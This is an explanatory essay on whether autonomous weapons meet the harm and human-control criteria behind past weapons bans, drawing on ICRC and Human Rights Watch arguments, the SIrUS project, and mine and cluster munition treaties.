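# Human control and unacceptable harm as criteria for banning weapons, and whether autonomous weapons meet them

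## The rules on weapons and the meaning of "autonomous weapon"

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human input. Navies have used such guns against incoming missiles for decades, and the usual definition also covers landmines. Campaigners and some lawyers want a treaty against autonomous weapons, or at least against the worst of them, and they argue partly from precedent. They say that already banned weapons injure civilians or combatants in ways people consider unacceptable (the harm criterion) and act, or have effects, outside adequate human control (the control criterion). They argue that autonomous weapons do the same, so states should ban them for the same reasons. Governments have discussed the question in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to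 draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Both criteria have roots in international humanitarian law, which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. This law limits weapons through general rules that apply to every weapon, including future ones, and through treaties on particular weapons.

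### The general rules

Two general prohibitions matter most here, and *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains both.

Article 35 protects combatants by prohibiting weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so the rule does not forbid wounding or killing them, only causing more harm than a military purpose requires. If a bullet has already put a soldier out of action and then explodes inside him, the extra injury gains the attacker nothing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets this law, sees the rule as a balance between humanity and military necessity. According to the ICRC's *Unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury*, the rule covers weapons that inevitably cause death or serious permanent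 disability. The rule is vague beyond such cases. *Weapons and IHL*, a guide by the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, notes that the rule's meaning remains unclear despite the ICRC's attempts to set objective criteria.

Article 51, which protects civilians, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, such as a rocket that cannot reliably hit anything smaller than a city. They also include attacks with a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, such as a contagious disease, which spreads from soldiers to everyone else. Aiming a weapon and limiting its effects are both forms of control, so this rule already partly reflects the control criterion.

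By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but some military powers had not. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Türkiye had not signed. Customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, imposes many of the same limits on states outside the protocol. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the ban on unnecessary suffering as rule 70 and the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature as rule 71. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *General Principles on the Use of Weapons*, found that rule 70 applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs points out that customary rules also bind armed groups. States can still dispute which rules are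 customary. At the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the wording of a report but denied that it reflected settled customary law.

A third general rule, in the same Article 35, forbids weapons that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. It plays little part in the debate over autonomous weapons.

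Other rules govern how people use weapons, including lawful ones. Distinction requires them to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precautions in attack requires planners and commanders, before and during an attack, to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be a military one. The law also protects anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This includes people who have clearly shown an intention to surrender, have been captured, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves,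 provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

Under the Martens Clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no specific rule applies. The clause is named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. How much it adds to the other rules is disputed, but campaigners rely on it because it lets them bring moral objections into a legal argument.

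A commander therefore has to establish that a weapon is lawful before considering the target, and the ICRC's online casebook follows the same order. Firing a rifle into a crowd of civilians is an unlawful use of a lawful weapon, whereas poison gas is unlawful even if only enemy soldiers breathe it. The law restricts some other weapons in certain situations. For example, aircraft may not drop incendiary bombs on a military objective located among a concentration of civilians (ICRC, 2017).

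The line is harder to draw for autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) proposes that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature unless people can use it lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A gun that fires at anything warm would fail this test if it were intended for use in a town, but might pass if it were intended for a warship in mid-ocean. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

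### Treaties on particular weapons

States have also written treaties on specific weapons. Some forbid only the use of a weapon, so a state may still stockpile it. Others also forbid making and possessing it.

| Year | Treaty | Weapon | What the treaty bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | St Petersburg Declaration | Explosive or incendiary bullets lighter than 400 grams | Use |
| 1899 | Hague Declaration | Bullets that expand or flatten in the body | Use |
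| 1925 | Geneva Protocol | Chemical and biological weapons | Use |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Possession (the 1925 protocol covers use) |
| 1980 | CCW Protocol I | Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | Use |
| 1980, amended 1996 | CCW Protocol II | Mines and booby traps | Some uses |
| 1980 | CCW Protocol III | Incendiary weapons | Some uses |
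| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Use and possession |
| 1995 | CCW Protocol IV | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Use and transfer |
| 1997 | Ottawa Convention | Anti-personnel mines | Use and possession |
| 2008 | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Cluster munitions | Use and possession |
| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Nuclear weapons | Use and possession |

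States now discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they decide by consensus. The treaty's full title refers to weapons that may be "Excessively Injurious" or "Have Indiscriminate Effects", which matches the two general prohibitions. The ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2021) describes the treaty as applying these two customary rules to specific weapons.

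A treaty binds only the states that join it, and they can leave. According to the ICRC's casebook, more than 160 states belong to the mine ban and 112 to the cluster munitions ban. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In March 2026, ThePrint reported that several European states had recently withdrawn from the mine ban over the threat from Russia.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

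No treaty in the table mentions autonomy, so the definition has to come from elsewhere. The ICRC's 2025 paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects one or more targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Many states and campaigners use substantially the same definition.

People first give an autonomous weapon a target profile, a generalised description of a target in terms that sensors can measure, such as the shape, heat, radar signature, or speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. A person then activates the weapon. From then on, its sensors take readings from the surroundings, and the weapon strikes when a reading matches the profile. The person who activated it does not choose the particular object or person it hits, and probably does not know in advance what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

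A person decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and someone may watch it and be able to switch it off. A weapon supervised in this way still meets the definition. The United States Department of Defense's wording, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats as the model of the standard view, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Nearly all autonomous weapons in service today have such a supervisor, according to the ICRC, and militaries generally use them against missiles, radars and warships in places where there are no civilians.

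Mines are the main exception to that restraint, and also the simplest autonomous weapon. The target profile of an anti-personnel mine with a pressure plate is a weight. The mine is victim-activated, meaning that the presence, proximity or contact of the person it harms sets it off, and whoever laid it may by then be far away or dead.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed to protect ships, is one of the more elaborate weapons that qualify as autonomous. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the gun searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. Some loitering munitions also qualify. These are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over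 an area until they find a target to dive into. The Israeli Harpy, a well-known example, homes in on radar emissions.

A drone with a remote pilot falls outside the definition when the pilot makes every decision about targets and force. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes this point against the habit of treating all military drones as autonomous. A missile that locks on to a tank chosen by a soldier is also outside the definition. The missile steers itself, but the ICRC does not count autonomy in navigation or in following a chosen target. Software that advises a commander on what to attack is excluded as well. It may shape the decision, but Sari distinguishes it from a weapon because it applies no force.

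The lock-on case becomes harder to classify when a person picks a group of targets. If an operator spots a column of six tanks and sends munitions to destroy it, either the operator or the munitions could be said to have selected the targets. The chair of the CCW expert group offered an interpretation in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations transcript. On that interpretation, the weapon need not count as autonomous if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified the particular formation. It does count if they have only named a category, such as any tank in the valley, and the weapon determines which objects to hit.

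A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The pressure plate in a mine is a mechanical device, and the Phalanx is older than modern machine learning. A missile that uses machine learning to track a tank that a soldier chose is also not an autonomous weapon. Artificial intelligence does affect the range of targets a weapon can recognise and how well anyone can predict what it will do.

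### Where definitions still differ

Lundgren and Wood contrast the standard definition with a "demanding" view, on which a weapon must have something closer to a mind of its own to count as autonomous. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis the Ministry of Defence could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. It has since softened the definition. Other demanding definitions require that the weapon be able to alter its own internal states or rules while operating. Lundgren and Wood object that this settles the legal question in advance, because a weapon that rewrites its own rules would almost certainly fail the legal review of new weapons. They also find the standard view too broad to be of much use, since a literal reading could include an attack dog.

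Even people who accept the standard wording disagree about what its verbs mean. Sari finds no agreed meaning for "selecting" a target. If it includes the operator's choice of a target category, selection is always partly human, and hardly any weapon selects targets without human intervention. If it means only the final match between a profile and a real object, the machine does all the selecting, but the definition leaves out the human contribution. Sari prefers to examine how the operator and the machine divide the work.

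The verb "identify" caused similar disagreement in the CCW talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists it among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, when the chair's draft referred only to weapons that "select and engage". By December, the verb was back in the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which read "identify, select, and engage". If a weapon has to perform all three tasks to meet the definition, a state can argue that its own weapon doesn't meet it because a person performs one of them.

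The text that states adopted in September 2026 describes weapons capable of doing all three "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair recorded that these words refer to a weapon's capability, not its designers' intent, so a weapon built to destroy equipment still counts if it can kill. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad, because falling debris from a missile interception can kill people on the ground. After states agreed on the text without a vote, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained instead that they had substantially diluted it in the last hours. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* lists the definition among the parts that appeared weaker.

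The ICRC's definition is wider than the CCW's because it does not depend on whether the weapon can kill. It covers landmines, which most states have banned, but also the Phalanx, which hardly anyone proposes to ban, so an argument against autonomous weapons as a class has to apply to both.

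## The argument from past bans, premise by premise

Two organisations, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, have put versions of this argument to governments. Human Rights Watch is a New York group that investigates abuses and campaigns for disarmament treaties, often with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. It relies mainly on the control criterion, while the ICRC starts from the general prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering. Neither presents harm and control as a single test for banning a weapon, so the two-part argument combines what they say separately.

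### Who makes the argument, and how

In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum written with the Harvard clinic for a CCW meeting in April 2016, Human Rights Watch argued that the idea of "meaningful human control" was already present in the bans on mines and on chemical and biological weapons, though no arms treaty contained the phrase. States adopted those bans partly because users could not control whom the weapons struck, or when, after laying the mines or releasing the gas or germs.

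The memorandum emphasizes an exception in the 1997 mine ban, which forbids victim-activated mines but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch concludes that control was a key factor in deciding which mines to ban. It also gives reasons for human control that don't depend on precedent. For example, a human operator may feel empathy and hold fire, and a court can punish a human for an unlawful attack.

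In her *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018), Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch, told delegates that disarmament law had a history of banning weapons over which there was no human control. She argued that states should ban autonomous weapons "for similar reasons", because they would select and attack targets without that control. She also made a stronger claim about motives than Human Rights Watch's 2016 memorandum, which said that worries about control led "in part" to the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Docherty said "in large part", but her short speech gave no new evidence for the change.

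Human Rights Watch has also explained past bans by the harm they were meant to prevent. Its *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) lists poison gas, biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as internationally banned, and attributes the bans on the last three of these to a desire to protect civilians better. That explanation fits mines and cluster munitions well but blinding lasers less well, since the ICRC places them among the weapons that states banned to spare soldiers unnecessary suffering.

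Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), for which Docherty was the lead writer, comes closest to using both criteria. It looks for a precedent for each part of the treaty that the Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted. On harm, it cites the phrases "unacceptable harm to civilians", from the declaration that launched the cluster munitions negotiations, and "unacceptable suffering", from the nuclear ban treaty. On control, it returns to mines and chemical and biological weapons.

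The report then proposes two prohibitions. The first, based on control, would cover weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, such as a system whose machine learning makes its effects unpredictable or impossible to explain. The second, based on dignity, would cover weapons that pick out people by data such as weight, heat or sound. Human Rights Watch objects that such weapons dehumanise the people they kill and could discriminate by age, sex or race. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but states would have to keep them under meaningful human control.

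Past weapons bans support the control-based prohibition much more directly than the dignity-based one. Human Rights Watch bases its dignity argument mainly on human rights law, beginning with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also finds dignity language in the cluster munitions treaty, but that language concerns the rights of victims and underlies the treaty's rules on helping survivors.

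In its 2025 paper, the ICRC draws two lessons from earlier treaties about what to prohibit. The first is that states have repeatedly limited weapons with indiscriminate effects, and have tightened the limits when they proved too weak. In 1996, for example, states amended the CCW's rules on mines to require measures such as fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines stay active. Most states still thought these rules inadequate for anti-personnel mines, and a year later they agreed to ban them completely. The ICRC considers this history especially relevant because anti-personnel mines are autonomous weapons.

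Weapons treaties also often protect people more strictly than objects. The 1997 ban covers anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. States have banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers against equipment. According to the ICRC, these bans have not held back similar technologies for use against objects.

The ICRC draws on these lessons to propose a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, and with limits on their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and how many strikes they can make. The paper adds that bans have worked best when states agreed to them before armies fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers, because military powers are reluctant to give up a weapon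 before their potential adversaries do.

### The argument in six steps

Combined, these texts yield the following argument:

1. The weapons that states have banned cause harm that people hold unacceptable.
2. Those weapons also escape human control.
3. States banned them because of these two features.
4. Autonomous weapons have the same two features.
5. States should treat like cases alike.
6. Therefore, states should ban autonomous weapons.

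Step 1 risks being circular. If the only evidence that people find a kind of harm unacceptable is that states banned the weapon that causes it, then every banned weapon automatically meets the harm criterion, and the criterion cannot explain the bans. Step 1 needs evidence from before the ban, such as doctors' reports on the wounds or counts of civilian casualties.

Step 2 covers two different failures of control. A person who lays a mine knows where it is and roughly how far its blast will reach, but doesn't know who will set it off. A person who releases a germ chooses the first target but can't limit what happens afterwards. Autonomous weapons with ordinary warheads are much more like mines, because the explosion is no harder to contain than that of any other warhead, but it is uncertain what the weapon will hit. The Human Rights Watch memorandum also compares them with chemical and biological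 weapons, saying that the effects of autonomous weapons are potentially uncontrolled because the weapons would make the life-and-death determinations. This comparison works only if "control" includes both the choice of target and the spread of effects. The broader the meaning of "control", the less similar two weapons need to be for both to lack it.

Step 3 is a claim about states' motives for past bans, and it is the hardest step to establish. Banned weapons could share a feature that had nothing to do with why states banned them. States may also have had other reasons. According to the ICRC, states writing weapons treaties tried to balance a weapon's military usefulness against the humanitarian, legal and ethical risks. If so, a weapon could have both features and stay legal because armies value it so highly.

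In Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn treats military usefulness as central and uses past treaties differently, as models for new rules. He proposes starting with the autonomous weapons that pose a high risk to civilians and have little military value. He would borrow the narrow scope of the mine ban, perhaps by covering only anti-personnel weapons that use machine learning. He would also borrow the graded lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restrict some chemicals more tightly than others. A ship's defensive gun would be in the least restricted tier.

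Armies might resist a broader ban because autonomous defensive systems can react much faster than people. Kallenborn reports that a person typically needs about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, while one German system can respond to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond. Someone who accepts both criteria could still think this speed makes the defensive system a different case from a mine.

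Step 4 depends on which weapons count as autonomous. In 2016, Human Rights Watch defined "fully autonomous weapons" as weapons that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Such weapons lack control by definition, so the dispute is over which actual weapons belong in the category. The standard definition includes supervised weapons, so campaigners who use it have to show that a given weapon lacks control. Under either definition, whether a weapon causes unacceptable harm is a separate factual question.

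Step 5 is a principle of consistency that few people would reject in the abstract, but it has force only if the cases are alike in the respects that matter. An armed drone whose battery dies after an hour and a mine that can kill a farmer decades after the war both lack an operator, but the difference in how long they stay dangerous may matter more. The principle also has less force against governments that never accepted the earlier bans, since a state outside the mine treaty can reject a ban on autonomous weapons without contradicting itself. The European states that recently left the treaty could say that their view of mines has changed, and consistency alone doesn't establish whether the old view or the new one is right.

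Even if every step holds, the conclusion applies only to autonomous weapons that have both features. The precedents are similarly narrow, since the mine treaty does not ban remotely detonated mines. The ICRC and the 2020 Human Rights Watch report accordingly call for banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. Banning the whole class would require a further argument, for instance that no workable line separates the acceptable weapons from the rest.

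### Three ways to combine the criteria

The six steps don't specify how harm and control are related. Perhaps a weapon must meet both criteria before states have reason to ban it, or perhaps either is enough. Or only harm may matter in itself, and control may matter because people get hurt when it is lost. These readings lead to different predictions about past bans.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would refute it |
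|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | Every banned weapon causes unacceptable harm and also escapes control | A banned weapon with only one of the features |
| Either is enough | States ban weapons that have one feature, even if they lack the other | A weapon with one feature that states considered banning and deliberately left legal |
| Control matters only because of harm | States tolerate uncontrolled weapons that do no unacceptable harm | A ban on an uncontrolled weapon that states believed would do no such harm |

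To refute the "either is enough" reading, the evidence has to show that governments considered a very harmful weapon and chose not to ban it. The fact that the weapon is still legal doesn't show this, because treaties take years to negotiate and governments may not have dealt with it yet.

If a ban requires both criteria, campaigners have the most to prove about autonomous weapons, because a convincing rebuttal on either harm or control would defeat their case. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets is also an early problem for this reading, since a soldier aims an exploding bullet like any other.

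If either criterion is enough on its own, a ban becomes much easier to justify. A weapon could be unacceptable because nobody controlled it, even if it never hit a civilian, or because of the wounds it caused, even if it was perfectly controlled. But this reading could also justify banning weapons that most states accept, such as anti-vehicle mines, which also explode without an operator. The ICRC comes close to this reading when it says that states protected people from certain weapons out of concern about indiscriminate effects, unnecessary suffering "or both". Those legal categories don't match the two criteria exactly, because an indiscriminate weapon typically lacks adequate control and harms civilians as a result, so it may meet both criteria at once.

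Human Rights Watch mostly treats control as a means of preventing harm when it discusses past bans. Its 2016 memorandum describes anti-personnel mines as "uncontrollable and thus indiscriminate", and its 2020 report attributes the mine, biological and chemical weapons treaties to a desire to avoid harm caused by a lack of control. If that reading is right, the case against autonomous weapons depends on evidence about who gets hurt. Brookings reports that supporters of military AI argue that machines make fewer errors because they don't get tired, frustrated or over-confident. If that proves true of autonomous weapons in combat, the precedents would give no reason to ban them and might even favour using them.

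Human Rights Watch would not accept that result, because its moral objection does not depend on casualties. Its memorandum describes states that believe no technical improvement could make it right to delegate a decision to kill. It also quotes the Holy See, which called it "fundamentally immoral" to use a weapon whose behaviour people cannot completely control. On this view, human control matters for its own sake. The view may be correct, but past bans do little to support it if states adopted them to prevent harm. Campaigners who want a precedent for it need a case in which states insisted on human control even though they thought the weapon would be safe without it.

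### Existing law and new law

"Autonomous weapons should be banned" can mean that the law already forbids them and states should admit it. It can also mean that the law permits at least some of them and states should change the law. The first claim needs evidence about what existing rules require, and the second needs evidence about which rules would be best.

The argument from past bans mainly supports the second claim. A treaty on mines does not cover drones, even if the two weapons are similar. An autonomous weapon is already unlawful only if it breaks a rule that applies to all weapons, such as the prohibition on indiscriminate weapons. Earlier treaties can help lawyers interpret such a rule, but the rule would apply without them.

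The ICRC makes both claims, but about different weapons. In its view, existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons altogether. The executive summary it added when it republished its paper singles out opaque systems, such as those in which machine learning changes how the weapon works after activation. Users cannot understand or predict what such systems will do, which potentially makes the systems indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC wants new limits on autonomous weapons that are not ruled out on this ground. It also wants a treaty to spell out the prohibitions it thinks already exist, because states disagree about what the present rules require.

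People who defend autonomous weapons often cite a lawful use, such as a weapon that fires only at tanks in an empty desert. One such example is enough to disprove the claim that all autonomous weapons are already illegal, but it is a much weaker reply to a proposal for new law. The ICRC points out that states have written treaties against weapons whose use the general rules did not absolutely prohibit. An army can fence and watch a minefield to keep civilians out, as the 1996 rules envisaged, but most states still decided to give up anti-personnel mines entirely.

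The great military powers have resisted a new treaty, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to Brookings. But a treaty could go further than existing law even where the two agree about use in battle. Human Rights Watch notes in its report that the bans on developing and stockpiling chemical weapons, mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons also apply in peacetime. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would therefore cover factories and police forces as well as armies at war.

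The Martens Clause complicates the distinction between existing and new law. Human Rights Watch invokes it against weapons without meaningful human control. If the clause makes the principles of humanity binding in their own right, a weapon that offends them is already illegal without a new treaty. If it only guides how states interpret and develop the law, the same moral objection is a reason to negotiate a treaty.

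## The harm criterion: injuries to civilians and combatants

"Unacceptable harm" covers two different wrongs. According to the ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, the states party to the Geneva Conventions called for reviews of new weapons to protect civilians from indiscriminate effects and combatants from unnecessary suffering. The wrong to combatants is the kind of wound the weapon causes, while the wrong to civilians is usually that it hit them at all, even if the wound is no worse than any other.

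The evidence for the two wrongs also differs. *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), by the Red Cross surgeon Robin Coupland, separated the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of its use. The design of a modern rifle determines how much energy its bullet can release into a body, up to about 2,500 joules, but the person holding it decides whether to aim at a soldier or fire into a crowd. Hospital records can therefore reveal harm to combatants, while harm to civilians appears mainly in counts of who was hurt. Anti-personnel mines are an exception, because their design explains both why they sever feet and why they injure civilians as well as soldiers.

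In these debates, "unacceptable" can mean three things: that the harm exceeds a measurable threshold, that it is out of proportion to the weapon's military usefulness, or that it is wrong whatever the benefit. An anti-tank missile that killed 40 per cent of the crew members it hit would exceed a threshold of 25 per cent, but the harm might still be in proportion if nothing less deadly would stop a tank. Someone who believes it is always wrong to burn people alive might reject the missile regardless of its death rate or military usefulness.

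### Wounds to combatants

The states that adopted the St Petersburg Declaration in 1868 held that the only legitimate aim in war was to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers was enough to achieve it. They concluded that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, went beyond that aim. The declaration does not condemn suffering that serves a military purpose, however severe. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1996, when it defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives".

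In *Means and Methods of Warfare*, Demeyere and Ruys identify two decisive factors in weighing suffering against military necessity: whether a less harmful weapon would bring similar military gains, and how much suffering to expect. They add that suffering is often hard to quantify in medical terms.

Expanding bullets illustrate the difficulty of using harm as a criterion. The "dum-dum" bullets that states banned in 1899 have an exposed lead tip, which spreads open in the body and makes a large wound. But the ban describes how the bullet is built, not the wound, and Coupland pointed out that a legal bullet fired at a higher velocity could do the same damage. Switzerland proposed testing ammunition for its potential to cause large wounds instead. Governments also don't treat such wounds as wrong in all circumstances. Many police forces use expanding bullets because they are less likely to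 pass through one person and hit another.

The 1980 ban on weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays addresses a clearer case of useless suffering. A glass splinter disables a soldier just as well whether or not a surgeon can find it, so its invisibility adds pain and danger but no military advantage. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) lists these fragments with poison and barbed weapons as examples that states have identified as inflicting needless injury. Armies gave up little under the ban, however, so it is weak evidence of how much harm governments would refuse to inflict with a weapon they valued.

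Blinding lasers were a harder case because they were expected to give armies an advantage. A laser beam is silent, travels at the speed of light and needs no ammunition. Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. Doctors knew of no successful treatment for a retina damaged by a laser. States adopted the ban in October 1995, after manufacturers had produced the first such weapons but before armies had brought them into general use.

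Defenders of blinding lasers argued that it was better to blind an enemy soldier than to kill him. Coupland replied that conventional weapons don't kill everyone they hit, so many of the soldiers a laser blinded would otherwise have survived with treatable wounds. He also cited the psychological shock of sudden blindness and the burden on a society whose soldiers return from war blind.

The ban is narrower than this reasoning might suggest. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding itself as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind permanently, and their version prevailed. Injuring a soldier with shrapnel, or accidentally with a laser rangefinder, is not unlawful merely because it blinds him. States therefore found it unacceptable to build a weapon to cause blindness, but did not find blindness unacceptable in itself. Their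 position still comes closer than the older bans to treating a harm to combatants as wrong whatever the benefit.

### The SIrUS project

In 1997 the ICRC tried to quantify unnecessary suffering. Its SIrUS project, short for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", brought together experts on weapons, medicine, law and communications. They used the injuries from ordinary bullets and explosives as a baseline, and proposed that weapons with foreseeably worse effects should count as causing unnecessary suffering. Their data came from military publications and from ICRC records on 26,636 wounded people.

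Under the proposal, a weapon would fail if its design foreseeably had any one of these effects:

- a specific disease, a specific abnormal physical or psychological state, or a specific and permanent disability or disfigurement
- the death of more than 25 per cent of casualties in the field, or more than 5 per cent of those who reached hospital
- grade 3 wounds, the most severe of the three grades in the Red Cross classification
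- effects for which doctors have no well-recognised and proven treatment.

The experts set the numbers just above what they had observed. Of 8,295 patients with bullet or fragment injuries, fewer than 10 per cent in either group had grade 3 wounds. Coupland also reported the following deaths among patients who reached ICRC hospitals within 24 hours of injury:

| Cause of injury | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
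|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 2,926 | 118 | 4.0% |
| Bullets | 2,706 | 124 | 4.6% |
| All mine injuries | 3,028 | 121 | 4.0% |
| Mine injuries leading to amputation | 890 | 55 | 6.2% |
| Burns | 102 | 19 | 18.6% |

Mine patients as a whole fall below the 5 per cent limit, and only the amputees exceed it. Coupland had a reason to look at amputees separately, since a buried mine typically destroys the foot or leg that sets it off. But a group selected for severe injuries will tend to have a higher death rate than a group that includes everyone hit by a bullet. His case against mines is stronger on the other criteria, because mines predictably cause a specific, permanent disability.

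Coupland claimed that every weapon already prohibited met at least one criterion. Chemical and biological weapons cause specific diseases or abnormal physical states, exploding bullets cause many deaths and large wounds, and blinding lasers cause an untreatable disability. His examples leave out fragments invisible to X-rays, which make a treatable wound needlessly hard to treat. It isn't obvious which criterion these fragments would meet.

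Anti-tank weapons can kill so many of a tank's crew that they appear to fail the mortality test, as Coupland acknowledged. He nevertheless concluded that the test could not condemn them, because armies needed them. This concession brought military usefulness back into a method meant to judge weapons by their medical effects.

Some governments also rejected judging a weapon by its effects alone, and some questioned the data. As Watts explains, most patients in ICRC hospitals were civilians, who lacked the training, equipment and medical staff that give soldiers immediate first aid. Their death rates might therefore be a poor measure of a weapon's effect on soldiers.

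By 1999 the ICRC had softened its proposal so that exceeding a threshold would no longer be decisive. It now asked states to check whether a weapon would cause any of these effects, weigh them against its military utility, and consider whether another lawful weapon could serve the same purpose. Even this version failed to win broad support at a January 2001 meeting of experts from 20 states. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) reports that these states included the United States, Russia and China. The ICRC abandoned the project that year.

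### Casualties among civilians

The case against landmines rested more on the number and identity of the victims than on their wounds. According to *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, a course unit on the mine and cluster munitions treaties, campaigners in the 1990s described mines as weapons of mass destruction in slow motion that killed someone every 20 minutes. That rate is about 26,000 deaths a year.

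Later counts are much lower. Landmine Monitor 2025, an annual survey published by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, lists 165,724 recorded casualties since the mine ban took effect in 1999. Common Dreams reports that 47,904 of them died, or fewer than 2,000 a year on average. The earlier figure was an estimate, while the Monitor includes only recorded casualties, so the gap does not measure what the treaty achieved. It could reflect fewer mines, an inflated estimate, missing records or all of these. However, the campaign's argument did not depend on the exact number if most of the victims were civilians and many were hurt after the fighting had ended.

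In 2025 mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports a 10 per cent increase from 2024. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties, and half of those civilians were children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines in a civil war, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, a rise of more than half, as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government. These totals include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, so they overstate the harm from mines alone.

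Cluster munitions raised a similar concern. These bombs, rockets or shells open in the air and scatter bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and then act much like mines. When CCW talks on cluster munitions stalled in 2006, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate separately, in what became known as the Oslo process. In February 2007 these governments committed to prohibiting cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". John Borrie's history of the negotiations, *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), takes its title from that phrase.

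The wording left open whether all cluster munitions caused such harm or only the worst models, and several governments wanted to keep types with low failure rates. The negotiators dealt with this by starting the definition with cluster munitions in general and then considering exceptions. This moved the burden of proof from the weapon's critics to its defenders, so a government that wanted to keep a model had to show why it should be exempt.

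The M85 is an Israeli bomblet with a mechanism meant to destroy it if it fails to explode on impact. Its supporters cited failure rates of around 1 per cent, but field surveys in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used it in 2006, suggested a rate nearer 10 per cent. This evidence weakened the case for exempting weapons based on laboratory or range tests. The final treaty exempted only a few types, including some munitions whose submunitions use sensors to find individual targets.

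The conditions for that exemption concern the weapon's effects on civilians. A government could not exempt a model by showing that it was useful in battle. The Oslo test therefore differed from the reasoning of 1868, under which usefulness determined whether suffering was permitted. Governments had already judged the harm unacceptable, so they had only to decide whether a particular weapon caused it. According to Human Rights Watch, the harm described in the treaty's preamble includes obstacles to economic development and to the return of displaced people, as well as deaths and injuries.

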